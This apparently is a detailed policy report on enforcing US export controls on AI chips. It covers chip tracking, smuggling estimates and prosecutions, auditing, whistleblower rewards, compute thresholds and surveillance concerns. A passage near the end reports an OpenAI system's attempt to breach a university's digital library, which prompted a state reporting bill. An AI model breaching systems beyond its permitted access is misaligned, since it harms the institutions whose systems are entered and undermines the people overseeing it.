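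Commerce could still order surprise visits through its regulations, because the word "periodic" does not rule them out. The deadlines are a more serious problem. The Act's first version gave Commerce 180 days to require a mechanism, and the March version gives it a year. Rehman calculates that better mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the Act passes. Commerce could move faster, and Rehman urges Americans to press it to do so.

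Rehman also wants the record of chips and their users to be compulsory. The June amendment, by contrast, weakened the reporting requirement. The March version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in an allowed place, but the June version says only that Commerce "may" include this duty. If Commerce leaves it out, an owner could lose contact with 500 chips and have no specific duty under the Act to report it. A reporting duty would be a small burden on honest owners and is the part of the system most likely to help BIS find missing chips.

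### Back doors and remote shut-off

Many opponents of chip tracking fear that it would create a back door (a way into a system that bypasses its owner's control), or that a government able to locate foreign-owned chips would soon want to switch them off. The ability to switch chips off remotely would give the United States enormous power over other countries' hospitals, banks and armed forces, and a hacker who stole the keys would have the same power.

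The best-known precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the National Security Agency designed and the US government proposed in 1993. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to a call. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the access system and still encrypt their calls. Few people wanted a telephone whose key the government held, and the project failed within a few years.

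China raised similar fears about AI chips in July 2025, when its internet regulator cited American tracking proposals and summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer cited the Clipper chip in arguing against kill switches. China also had a commercial motive, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the episode shows that even a proposal to track chips can give a foreign government a reason, or an excuse, to discourage purchases.

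Supporters reply that a location check has much less access than the Clipper chip had. The CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for AI safety laws, says that the software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not its models, data or calculations, and that companies already collect more sensitive information, such as power use. This is a good answer to the fear of spying, because the landmark sends a random number and receives a signature, which reveals almost nothing beyond the chip's approximate location. Badly written firmware could still give hackers a new way in.

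The ability to track a chip is separate from the ability to shut it down. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's software cannot disable a GPU. The June amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that restricts where a chip will work. This does not ban Commerce from requiring either one, and the amendment preserves whatever other powers the department has.

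Opponents can also point out that one supporter, Foster, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Infobae. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foreign owners who accept location checks therefore have some reason to worry about a later demand for control. Congress could reassure them by explicitly banning remote shut-off in the Chip Security Act, but that would give up the most effective way to make a smuggled chip useless.

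If governments ever adopted licences, they could reduce the danger by requiring several countries to approve a shutdown, so that no single government could order one. Publishing the design would also help. The FlexHEG proposal recommends open-source security designs for the guarantee processor, which foreign engineers could examine for hidden functions. The engineers would still need a way to confirm that the factory's chips matched the published design.

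## Why is enforcement after sale so difficult?

Governments cannot yet track AI chips reliably, so nobody knows how many have gone to places where US law forbids sending them. Researchers estimate the number from indictments, news reports and the resale market in China. Their estimates vary widely, but most are in the hundreds of thousands.

### How many chips have reached China illegally?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Later estimates build on this report, which was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In its model, shell companies bought small quantities from resellers, while cloud companies set up as fronts bought large quantities from server builders or chip designers and sent some of the chips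 on to China.

Nobody knows how many such companies there are or how much they order, so Grunewald and Fist gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, based on reported cases where possible. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each quantity, calculates the total and repeats the process many times. The median total was about 140,000, and the plausible totals ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

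A search of three Chinese online marketplaces also found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips, so the listings only weakly support the estimate.

The most detailed estimate since then is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute, which used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first started with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of resellers in China by the number of chips each might handle in a year, which gave about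 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power.

The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 percent, with 25 percent as its middle value. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases did reach China, the total smuggled there would be about 190,000 at 80 percent detection and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

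Two of the known cases, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter, as cited by Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
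| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates differ mostly because Epoch AI's also covers 2025, when smugglers reportedly moved many of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each of which counts as more than two H100s. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's figure is 169,000 chips, slightly above CNAS's.

A November 2026 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis was much higher. It put the restricted Nvidia hardware that had reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis did not publish a number of chips, but Tom's Hardware calculated that 1.5 gigawatts would supply 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each or about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts. Either number would be above the top of Epoch AI's range, though SemiAnalysis probably covered most of an additional year.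 If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment, the number of chips would be considerably lower.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how customs offices classify goods seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than $3 billion.

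Searches of public documents find far less. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and it considers its total almost certainly too low (C4ADS, 2026).

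Nvidia maintains that smuggling hardly matters. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and said tens of millions of GPUs were in service in approved countries. This may be consistent with Epoch AI's count of known cases, which covers about 157,000 chips, or roughly half a percent of 30 million. The disagreement is about how much smuggling remains undiscovered, which court cases cannot settle.

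### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The buyer claimed to be the final user but sent many of the servers on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

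Super Micro's compliance staff had several chances to notice. The paperwork named the Southeast Asian company as the user, but prosecutors say the defendants and that company's executives falsified it. Super Micro also audited the customer's stock in August 2025. TechRadar reports that the auditor was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the customer had paid for, and received photos and videos of dummy servers instead.

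The audit therefore did not uncover the diversion. BIS told Super Micro that the customer was sending its orders to China, and Super Micro arranged a second audit. It also involved dummy servers, but this time BIS put a hold on the customer's shipments. When Commerce Department officials inspected the stock themselves, the defendants allegedly tried the same deception, and surveillance cameras filmed the preparations.

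Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, and Chang remained a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

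### The Earthmade case

On 1 October 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) alleges that Lui smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China by using false paperwork and routing shipments through other countries. Lui has not been convicted.

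Prosecutors say Earthmade bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 after telling American manufacturers that permitted customers outside China would use them. At the time, sending them to Malaysia or Singapore required no licence, so no official had to review the sales beforehand. Since November 2026, such shipments have generally needed a licence.

In January 2024, Lui allegedly emailed a co-conspirator about a Malaysian company that wanted 70 servers. The attached compliance form indicated that the company understood it must not send them to restricted destinations, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). Earthmade then ordered 27 of the servers for about $7.6 million. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that a packing list showed the servers went to Kuala Lumpur, but a co-conspirator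 allegedly told a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China. The form was a weak safeguard because a smuggler can easily sign a false promise, and nobody seems to have checked the servers themselves to see whether it was kept.

The payments were easier to trace. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. It is odd for shipping companies to pay for that many servers, but a manufacturer dealing with Earthmade would probably not have known who was paying Earthmade. The arrest came almost two years after the last payment. As Rajaraman and colleagues note, investigators in cases like this one had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records because the chips sent back no data.

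### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The claims against Megaspeed rest mainly on inventory figures and press reports. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia found hardware equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 might have been in storage, in transit or in another company's data centre, or they might have gone to China. Megaspeed says there is no evidence of illicit exports.

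DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Jensen Huang'ın ayrılışında Çin'e kaçırılan milyarlarca dolarlık çiplerin etkisi olabilir* relays a larger allegation, from the news site The Information, that a former Megaspeed executive helped move about 240,000 GPUs to China. This is harder to believe because the number far exceeds the company's reported imports, so many of the chips would have had to come from elsewhere.

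In this case the count produced a warning. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to New York Times reporting described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, but the listing does not bring back any chips.

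The case became a political crisis in October. Members of both parties questioned whether Nvidia had too much influence over the officials responsible for policing it, and pressed for investigations and for chip controls in the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act.

### Who is liable after a resale?

Someone who diverts chips has usually bought them from a company that can say it did not know they would be diverted. Suppose a server builder sells 50 servers to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller sells them to a trading company, which ships them to Shenzhen without a licence. The trading company has broken US law even though it is foreign because, in a phrase Avellar and Grunewald quote, "the law follows the goods".

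The reseller is liable if it knew of the plan or ignored red flags. The same standard applies to the distributor and the builder, but they may never have heard of the trading company, so their knowledge is much harder to prove. If the builder finds out a year later, it must stop servicing the machines, but that does not make its original sale illegal.

Prosecutors need evidence of what each person knew, usually from emails, private messages or a cooperating witness. The Super Micro and Earthmade cases both rely heavily on such evidence. It takes time to collect, and careful smugglers put less in writing.

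Resellers also have a strong financial reason not to ask questions. If each of the 27 Earthmade servers held eight H100s, the price was about $35,000 per chip. In another 2024 case, a smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, or $50,000 each. The servers and terms may have differed, but a 40 percent markup on such expensive goods would more than cover the cost of false paperwork. According to CNAS, AI chip companies also generally lack defence companies' long experience with sensitive exports.

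One answer would be to make the builder pay whenever its servers turn up in China. Builders would then check much more carefully, but they would probably also stop selling through small resellers, which would hurt the honest universities and start-ups that buy from those resellers. A milder rule would presume knowledge if the seller of a large order could not say, a few months later, who had the chips. The November rule already applies a similar presumption to sellers whose data-centre customers will not describe their own clients.

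Such a rule would need better records, because BIS's filings could show what Megaspeed imported but not what remained in its buildings. Grunewald and Fist proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever controlled chips were exported, reexported or sold to a new owner. Smugglers would not file honest notices, but failing to file one would itself be a violation, and easier to prove than a plan to divert chips.

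### Foreign owners and their governments

BIS can fine a foreign company without going to court, but collecting the money is difficult if the company has no assets in the United States. Criminal cases require an arrest, and often extradition. Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, has so far avoided both. Investigators may need help from a foreign reseller's government just to see its accounts.

American investigators do better at home, where they can reach the people, warehouses and bank accounts involved. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that, in Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling AI hardware and the authorities had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. But once chips are in China, selling them is not illegal, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese police have no reason under Chinese law to help.

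The countries in between have mixed interests. Malaysia wants to be a centre for data centres and chip manufacturing, and strict checks on every server could send investors elsewhere. But it also depends on continued access to American chips. In March 2025 its trade minister said Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and the government planned tighter rules (Fortune, 2025).

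Singapore charged three people with fraud in early 2025 in a case involving $390 million of servers. In November 2026 its Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation to its investigation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro said it had been responsive. If the ministry is right, the obstacle in that case was an American company rather than a reluctant foreign government.

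American policy has also made it harder for the United States to ask other governments for help. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments. Still, a Malaysian official might reasonably wonder why Malaysia should spend money stopping a trade that Washington was preparing to license. The United States can answer that a licence lets it choose the buyers and the chips, but that argument is subtler than the case for a ban.

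### What BIS can afford

BIS has a small budget for supervising trade on this scale. In mid-2025 its total budget was $191 million a year. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with the $55 million a year that BIS spent on enforcement. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on new controls on Russia and AI chips.

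The White House requested $313 million for BIS for the 2026 fiscal year and $450 million for 2027. The 2027 request is more than double the 2025 budget but less than a fifth of what the customer in the Super Micro case allegedly spent on servers. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would not fully close the gap, partly because the agency's technology is outdated. They therefore favour checks that private companies can carry out, with BIS investigating suspicious results.

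More funding for enforcement could still pay for itself through penalties. Grunewald and Fist estimated that several 2024 smuggling cases could each have led to penalties of over $200 million. That assumes BIS could find a defendant able to pay, which would be easier with a large American manufacturer than with a shell company.

### Private auditors

If BIS accredited private auditors, they could visit data centres to count chips and could also review sellers' customer checks. The main advantage is that the number of auditors could grow with the number of chips, since exporters or owners would pay for the audits.

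But whoever pays an auditor may also influence the result. In an extreme example, the customer in the Super Micro audit allegedly paid for the auditor's entertainment while somebody else supplied the pictures. An accredited auditor might behave better for fear of losing its licence, but it would still want to be hired again and might struggle to get work if it often found missing chips.

A 2013 study in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned private auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their pollution measurements. The auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. BIS could do the same with chips by choosing the auditors itself, charging owners a fixed fee and sending its own staff to recheck a few sites each year. This would cost more than letting companies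 pick their auditors, but audits that nobody can trust would do harm by giving smugglers a certificate to show their suppliers.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Smuggling thousands of servers requires many people, including drivers, warehouse staff, accountants and salespeople. Any of them might report it for a large enough reward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Mike Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information. If the act had applied to the $140 million settlement of 2025, an informant could have received $14 million to $42 million.

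BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports, and an investigation would have to be opened within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawfully reporting violations. Federal employees could not claim rewards for doing their jobs, and people on terrorism or sanctions lists could not claim rewards at all, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

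The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. It is not among the four chip bills that Lau and colleagues name as candidates for the defence bill. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse in early January unless the House passes it by then.

The model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The programme has paid whistleblowers over $2.2 billion since 2011. Because it awards them the same percentages of penalties, CNAS infers that their tips led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. Some of those penalties might have been imposed without a tip, but the programme has clearly persuaded insiders to come forward.

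Rewards would probably work best against companies with American assets. A warehouse worker in Malaysia who exposed a shell company might get nothing, because BIS could not collect the fine, and American protections against dismissal would be hard to enforce there. Congress could fix part of this by letting BIS pay a modest fixed reward from the same fund whenever a tip led to the recovery of chips. The 60-day deadline could also lead an agency with few investigators to pull staff from larger cases to handle many weak but plausible reports. Rewards are still the most promising of the remedies, because an insider can reveal a false document or a staged inspection that an outsider would accept.

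### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

The November rule is harsher. It requires licences for five countries, and BIS has threatened import restrictions. These measures give governments a reason to act that a request for help does not. A country that earns billions from data centres would lose far more from being cut off than it would spend on customs inspectors.

These measures also hurt honest owners, because a data centre in Thailand with perfect records cannot make Thai customs officers check other people's shipments. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice, which makes it hard for a government to know what it must improve.

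Smugglers can also change their routes. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly reached China. The accused allegedly declared Japan as the destination, and neither Taiwan nor Japan is on the list of five. If BIS added every country smugglers had used, it would soon be restricting some of the United States' closest partners.

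Penalties would be fairer if BIS published the conditions for lifting them. It could ask a government to share its import records, admit inspectors at short notice and prosecute false declarations. Once the government had done so, BIS could restore easier licensing. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use would be a good start if American officials could see the figures and somebody checked them against the machines.

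## Which owners should be covered, and what would the duties miss?

BIS cannot supervise everyone who owns an AI chip, so any duty needs a threshold for which owners it covers. A high threshold leaves out people who could do serious harm with modest hardware, while a low one burdens universities, hospitals and small firms that have done nothing wrong. Lawmakers and researchers have chosen thresholds that differ by a factor of several thousand, but this is hard to see because they use different units.

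### The thresholds in H100s

Some thresholds apply to the hardware someone has, and others to the size of a training run. To compare them, one has to assume how long and how hard the chips work. If a cluster runs for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) and its chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, each H100 performs:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The main thresholds then convert as follows:

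- The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already uses H100s. Its registration duty starts above 16 H100-equivalents.
- Section 744.24 of the export rules starts above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s.
- SB 1047 would have covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,500 to 101,000 H100s, depending on the number format.
- Egan and Heim wanted checks on customers who used about as much computing as GPT-4's training took. Epoch AI puts that at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the work of about 6,800 H100s for 90 days.

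| Threshold | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | 4.9 × 10²² | 50 years | 500 years |
| Section 744.24 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 13 months | More than 10 years |
| Egan and Heim | 6,800 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| SB 1047 | 50,500 to 101,000 | 1.6 to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3 to 6 days | 1 to 2 months |

The last two columns use the thresholds in two laws on AI developers, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* summarises. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers to be open about their models and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. A developer would need about 3,250 H100s to cross the European threshold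 in 90 days and about 32,500 to cross the Californian one in the same time.

### What falls below each line

In 90 days, a customer at the section 744.24 threshold can perform less than a quarter of the European figure and about 2 percent of the Californian one. That rate of computing is still enough to train a strong model within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024. At 40 percent use, 758 H100s could do that much computation in about four months. WilmerHale's description of the threshold as "notably low" is therefore fair about how many companies it affects, but much less so about what those companies could do. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, which a threshold at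 the European level would have let a capable Chinese laboratory do.

Specialised models are harder to catch with a hardware threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousandth of its general threshold. At 40 percent use, 758 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about four days and 16 H100s in six months. A hardware threshold that reliably caught such models would have to be close to the one in the draft treaty. Biden's order avoided this problem by putting the duty on the developer, who knows what the training data are. A compute provider usually doesn't know, because training on gene sequences looks much like training on legal documents from outside the chip.

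### The same ability for less computing

Thresholds based on computing also go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A duty that began at 10²⁶ operations would have missed some of the most capable models of 2026.

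In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar rate of about 400 percent a year. Both are within the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites. The time until a given owner can train a model as good as today's is:

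years = log(C / B) / log(r)

C is the number of FLOP the model takes to train today, B is the number the owner's chips can perform in the time available, and r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If the model takes 10²⁶ FLOP now and the owner has 90 days to train it, then at Ho and colleagues' rate an owner with 758 H100s would have to wait about two years before being able to do so, and an owner with 16 would have to wait a little over four. These estimates depend heavily on r, which is uncertain. The owner of 758 H100s would wait almost three and a half years if r were 3, but only eleven months if it were 60.

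These figures assume that progress continues at the same rate and that gains on benchmarks carry over to dangerous abilities, neither of which is certain. Leading developers also benefit from better algorithms. By the time a small owner can train today's best model, governments and security companies should have much better ones, and will have had years to see what the older one can do. Ball argues for concentrating on the frontier for this reason, because it lets the state see what many more people will soon have. The argument is good if defenders use the time, but weak for abilities that are much easier to use in an attack than to defend against, such as designing a pathogen.

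Kaplan also wrote that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a company that stays below 10²⁶ FLOP on every model may still use a very large cluster. A customer's total hardware use over a year may therefore be a better sign of what it can do than the size of its largest run.

### Misuse that needs only a capable model

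Duties on the owners of large clusters can help against someone who has to train a dangerous model. These duties help against a fraudster or hacker who can use an existing model only if the criminal rents a lot of computing.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make misuse of existing models much harder to prevent. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so even an owner who stays within the limit of the draft treaty, the strictest proposal, might be able to run one of these models. Smaller models need only one chip. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but Ball notes that anyone with the weights can remove such safeguards, often with very little computing.

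Barnett accepts this gap. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, on the grounds that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If a developer released one that was, governments would have to find and monitor even very small clusters. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks this might be too difficult. Ordering everyone to delete the model wouldn't solve the problem either, because nobody could confirm that every copy was gone.

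In such a case, the developer's decision to publish the weights matters most, and no duty on hardware owners can reverse it. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the risk they added, but thought this could change with later models.

Large clusters may still matter for the misuse of finished models. Many recent models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, which takes more computing. A group that wanted thousands of copies of a model to spend weeks looking for flaws in banking software would need a lot of chips. Barnett suggests that such work might be possible only on clusters that governments would already be monitoring. This is a good reason for customer checks to cover inference as well as training.

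KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push to rein in* (2026) describes a planned bill that would make data-centre owners in New Mexico report any "anomalous" use they detect by their AI company customers, or face financial penalties. The bill responds to an OpenAI system's attempt to breach the University of New Mexico's digital library in May 2026, which the university learned about four months later from a newspaper. The legislative session starts in January 2027, and the bill may change before then.

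A duty of this kind could catch misuse that a size threshold would miss. But an owner that does not look for anomalies will not detect any, so the bill would give owners a reason not to look unless it also required some monitoring or, like the export rules, barred them from deliberately avoiding finding out about them. It would also have to define "anomalous", because a customer's chip use can jump tenfold when it starts a new training run, and a fraud operation can run for a year without a noticeable change in use.

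### Older and weaker chips

Export rules apply only to chips above a certain level of performance, so an owner can have any number of weaker ones. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), BIS added performance density as a second measure in October 2023 to stop people from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 falls under the rules only if its performance density is at least 3.2.

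Nvidia's V100, its leading data-centre chip from 2017 to 2020, falls just outside these limits. It can perform 125 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,000, and its area of 815 square millimetres gives it a density of about 2.5. Six thousand V100s have a total TPP of 12,000,000, the figure in section 744.24, but a Malaysian company could rent them all to a Chinese laboratory without a licence under that section. The laboratory would use more electricity, since 6,000 V100s draw up to 1.8 megawatts, while 758 H100s with about the same total TPP draw about 0.5. It would also have to split its work among eight times as many chips. These drawbacks deter training a large model fairly effectively, but deter running a small one much less.

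TPP also doesn't measure memory. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so the same number of each reaches the threshold. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which makes it considerably more useful for running large models, because they must fit in memory.

Few proposals cover gaming hardware, for good reasons. Millions of people own graphics cards, and a single card can run a small model, so preventing this would amount to supervising home computers. Barnett concedes that if one consumer card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI by regulating computing power would probably become infeasible.

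### Training split among small sites

In May 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* found that developers could split the training of powerful models among many sites that are each too small to require registration. This weakens any threshold based on the size of a single cluster.

The paper mainly proposes requiring registration above a certain amount of memory as well as a certain speed, because a site's memory limits the size of the model it can help train. It also recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and searching company accounts for unexplained spending on hardware. Barnett adds that governments could lower the maximum size of unregistered clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. A skilled adversary might disguise the traffic, and lower limits would make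 the tracking more intrusive for everyone else.

BIS already deals with part of the problem by counting "linked data centers" together, but it is unclear whether several unrelated providers would meet that definition just because one customer's machines exchanged data. BIS could clarify this when it responds to comments on the rule.

Registration by owner would help too. If a company has 40 sites with 16 H100s each, a rule about clusters covers none of them, but a rule about total holdings would count all 640 chips. Honest companies could comply easily, since they know what they own. A dishonest one would have to create many separate firms, each needing bank accounts, premises and suppliers that investigators could connect.

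### Chips outside American control

Duties under US export law cover chips within US jurisdiction, and China increasingly makes its own. BIS has claimed authority over some of those too. In May 2025 guidance, it presumed that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips were made in violation of US export rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). On that presumption, anyone in the world who used, sold, financed or serviced one would be violating General Prohibition 10.

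This could deter a data-centre company in Thailand that needs American chips and American banks, but it will hardly affect a company in Shanghai that has neither. It also does nothing to make the owner of Ascend chips check its customers, because US law treats the chips as forbidden and so sets no conditions for using them responsibly. A Chinese company that buys H200s under the licensing policy BIS adopted in January 2026, however, must screen its remote users and secure its site. The United States thus has more influence over how Chinese companies look after chips it sells them than over how they look after chips it tries to deny them, although selling the chips also adds to China's computing power.

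Stricter duties on owners of American chips could increase demand for Chinese ones. A Southeast Asian owner with many Chinese customers might prefer Huawei hardware if owning American chips meant identifying every customer's shareholders, answering location checks and risking the loss of its supply. How many owners switched would depend on whether China could spare enough chips for export, how good those chips were, and how seriously owners took the threat of American penalties.

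Only an agreement between governments would close this gap. The draft treaty would bind both China and the United States, but each would need confidence that the other had no large hidden stock of chips. Barnett notes that armed forces may refuse to let rivals inspect their data centres, and that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips beforehand. A few countries that refused to take part might yield to diplomatic or economic pressure, but the plan would fail if they had enough untracked chips for a large training run.

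### What lower thresholds cost small owners

Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh most on the smallest owners. A university department with 24 H100s, at about $31,000 each, has hardware worth $744,000. If registering it, keeping records and dealing with inspectors took one employee at $100,000 a year, compliance would cost 13 percent of the hardware's price every year. A company with 50,000 H100s could hire ten such people for less than 0.1 percent of its hardware's price a year.

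Lowering a coverage threshold from 1,000 chips to 16 would add many owners but comparatively little computing power. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance.

Ball also worries that a fixed threshold at today's frontier will gradually come to cover smaller firms that may lack the staff to comply, and would therefore regulate companies instead of models. SB 53 partly does this, since its duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*.

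The number of chips an owner has is a better guide than its revenue to the harm that others could do with them. A new cloud company may have borrowed billions to buy chips before it has earned anything, and a shell company set up to rent 2,000 H100s for a foreign army may never have any revenue. A revenue test would spare universities and start-ups, but it could also exempt both of these companies.

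Making duties voluntary is another way to protect small firms. Ball proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify AI developers that opt in, and that certified developers be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Compute providers would gain little from a similar arrangement, because current law rarely holds them liable for what their customers do, and they would have to give up money and privacy to join. A provider that depended on customers nobody else would accept would not opt in.

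### Surveillance and the power of large providers

With lower thresholds, more people have to explain to a company or a government what they are computing. Those records could also reveal, for example, which journalists or opposition groups were running their own models. Governments could also go well beyond collecting information. Ball describes a "Compute Reserve" that would raise or lower the computing power available on the market, much as a central bank does with money.

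Sastry and colleagues, who support compute governance, proposed five guardrails against such dangers:

- leave out small-scale AI computing and computing that has nothing to do with AI
- use and develop methods that protect privacy
- control computing in advance only where the risk justifies it
- review regularly which technologies the rules cover
- surround every control with substantive and procedural safeguards

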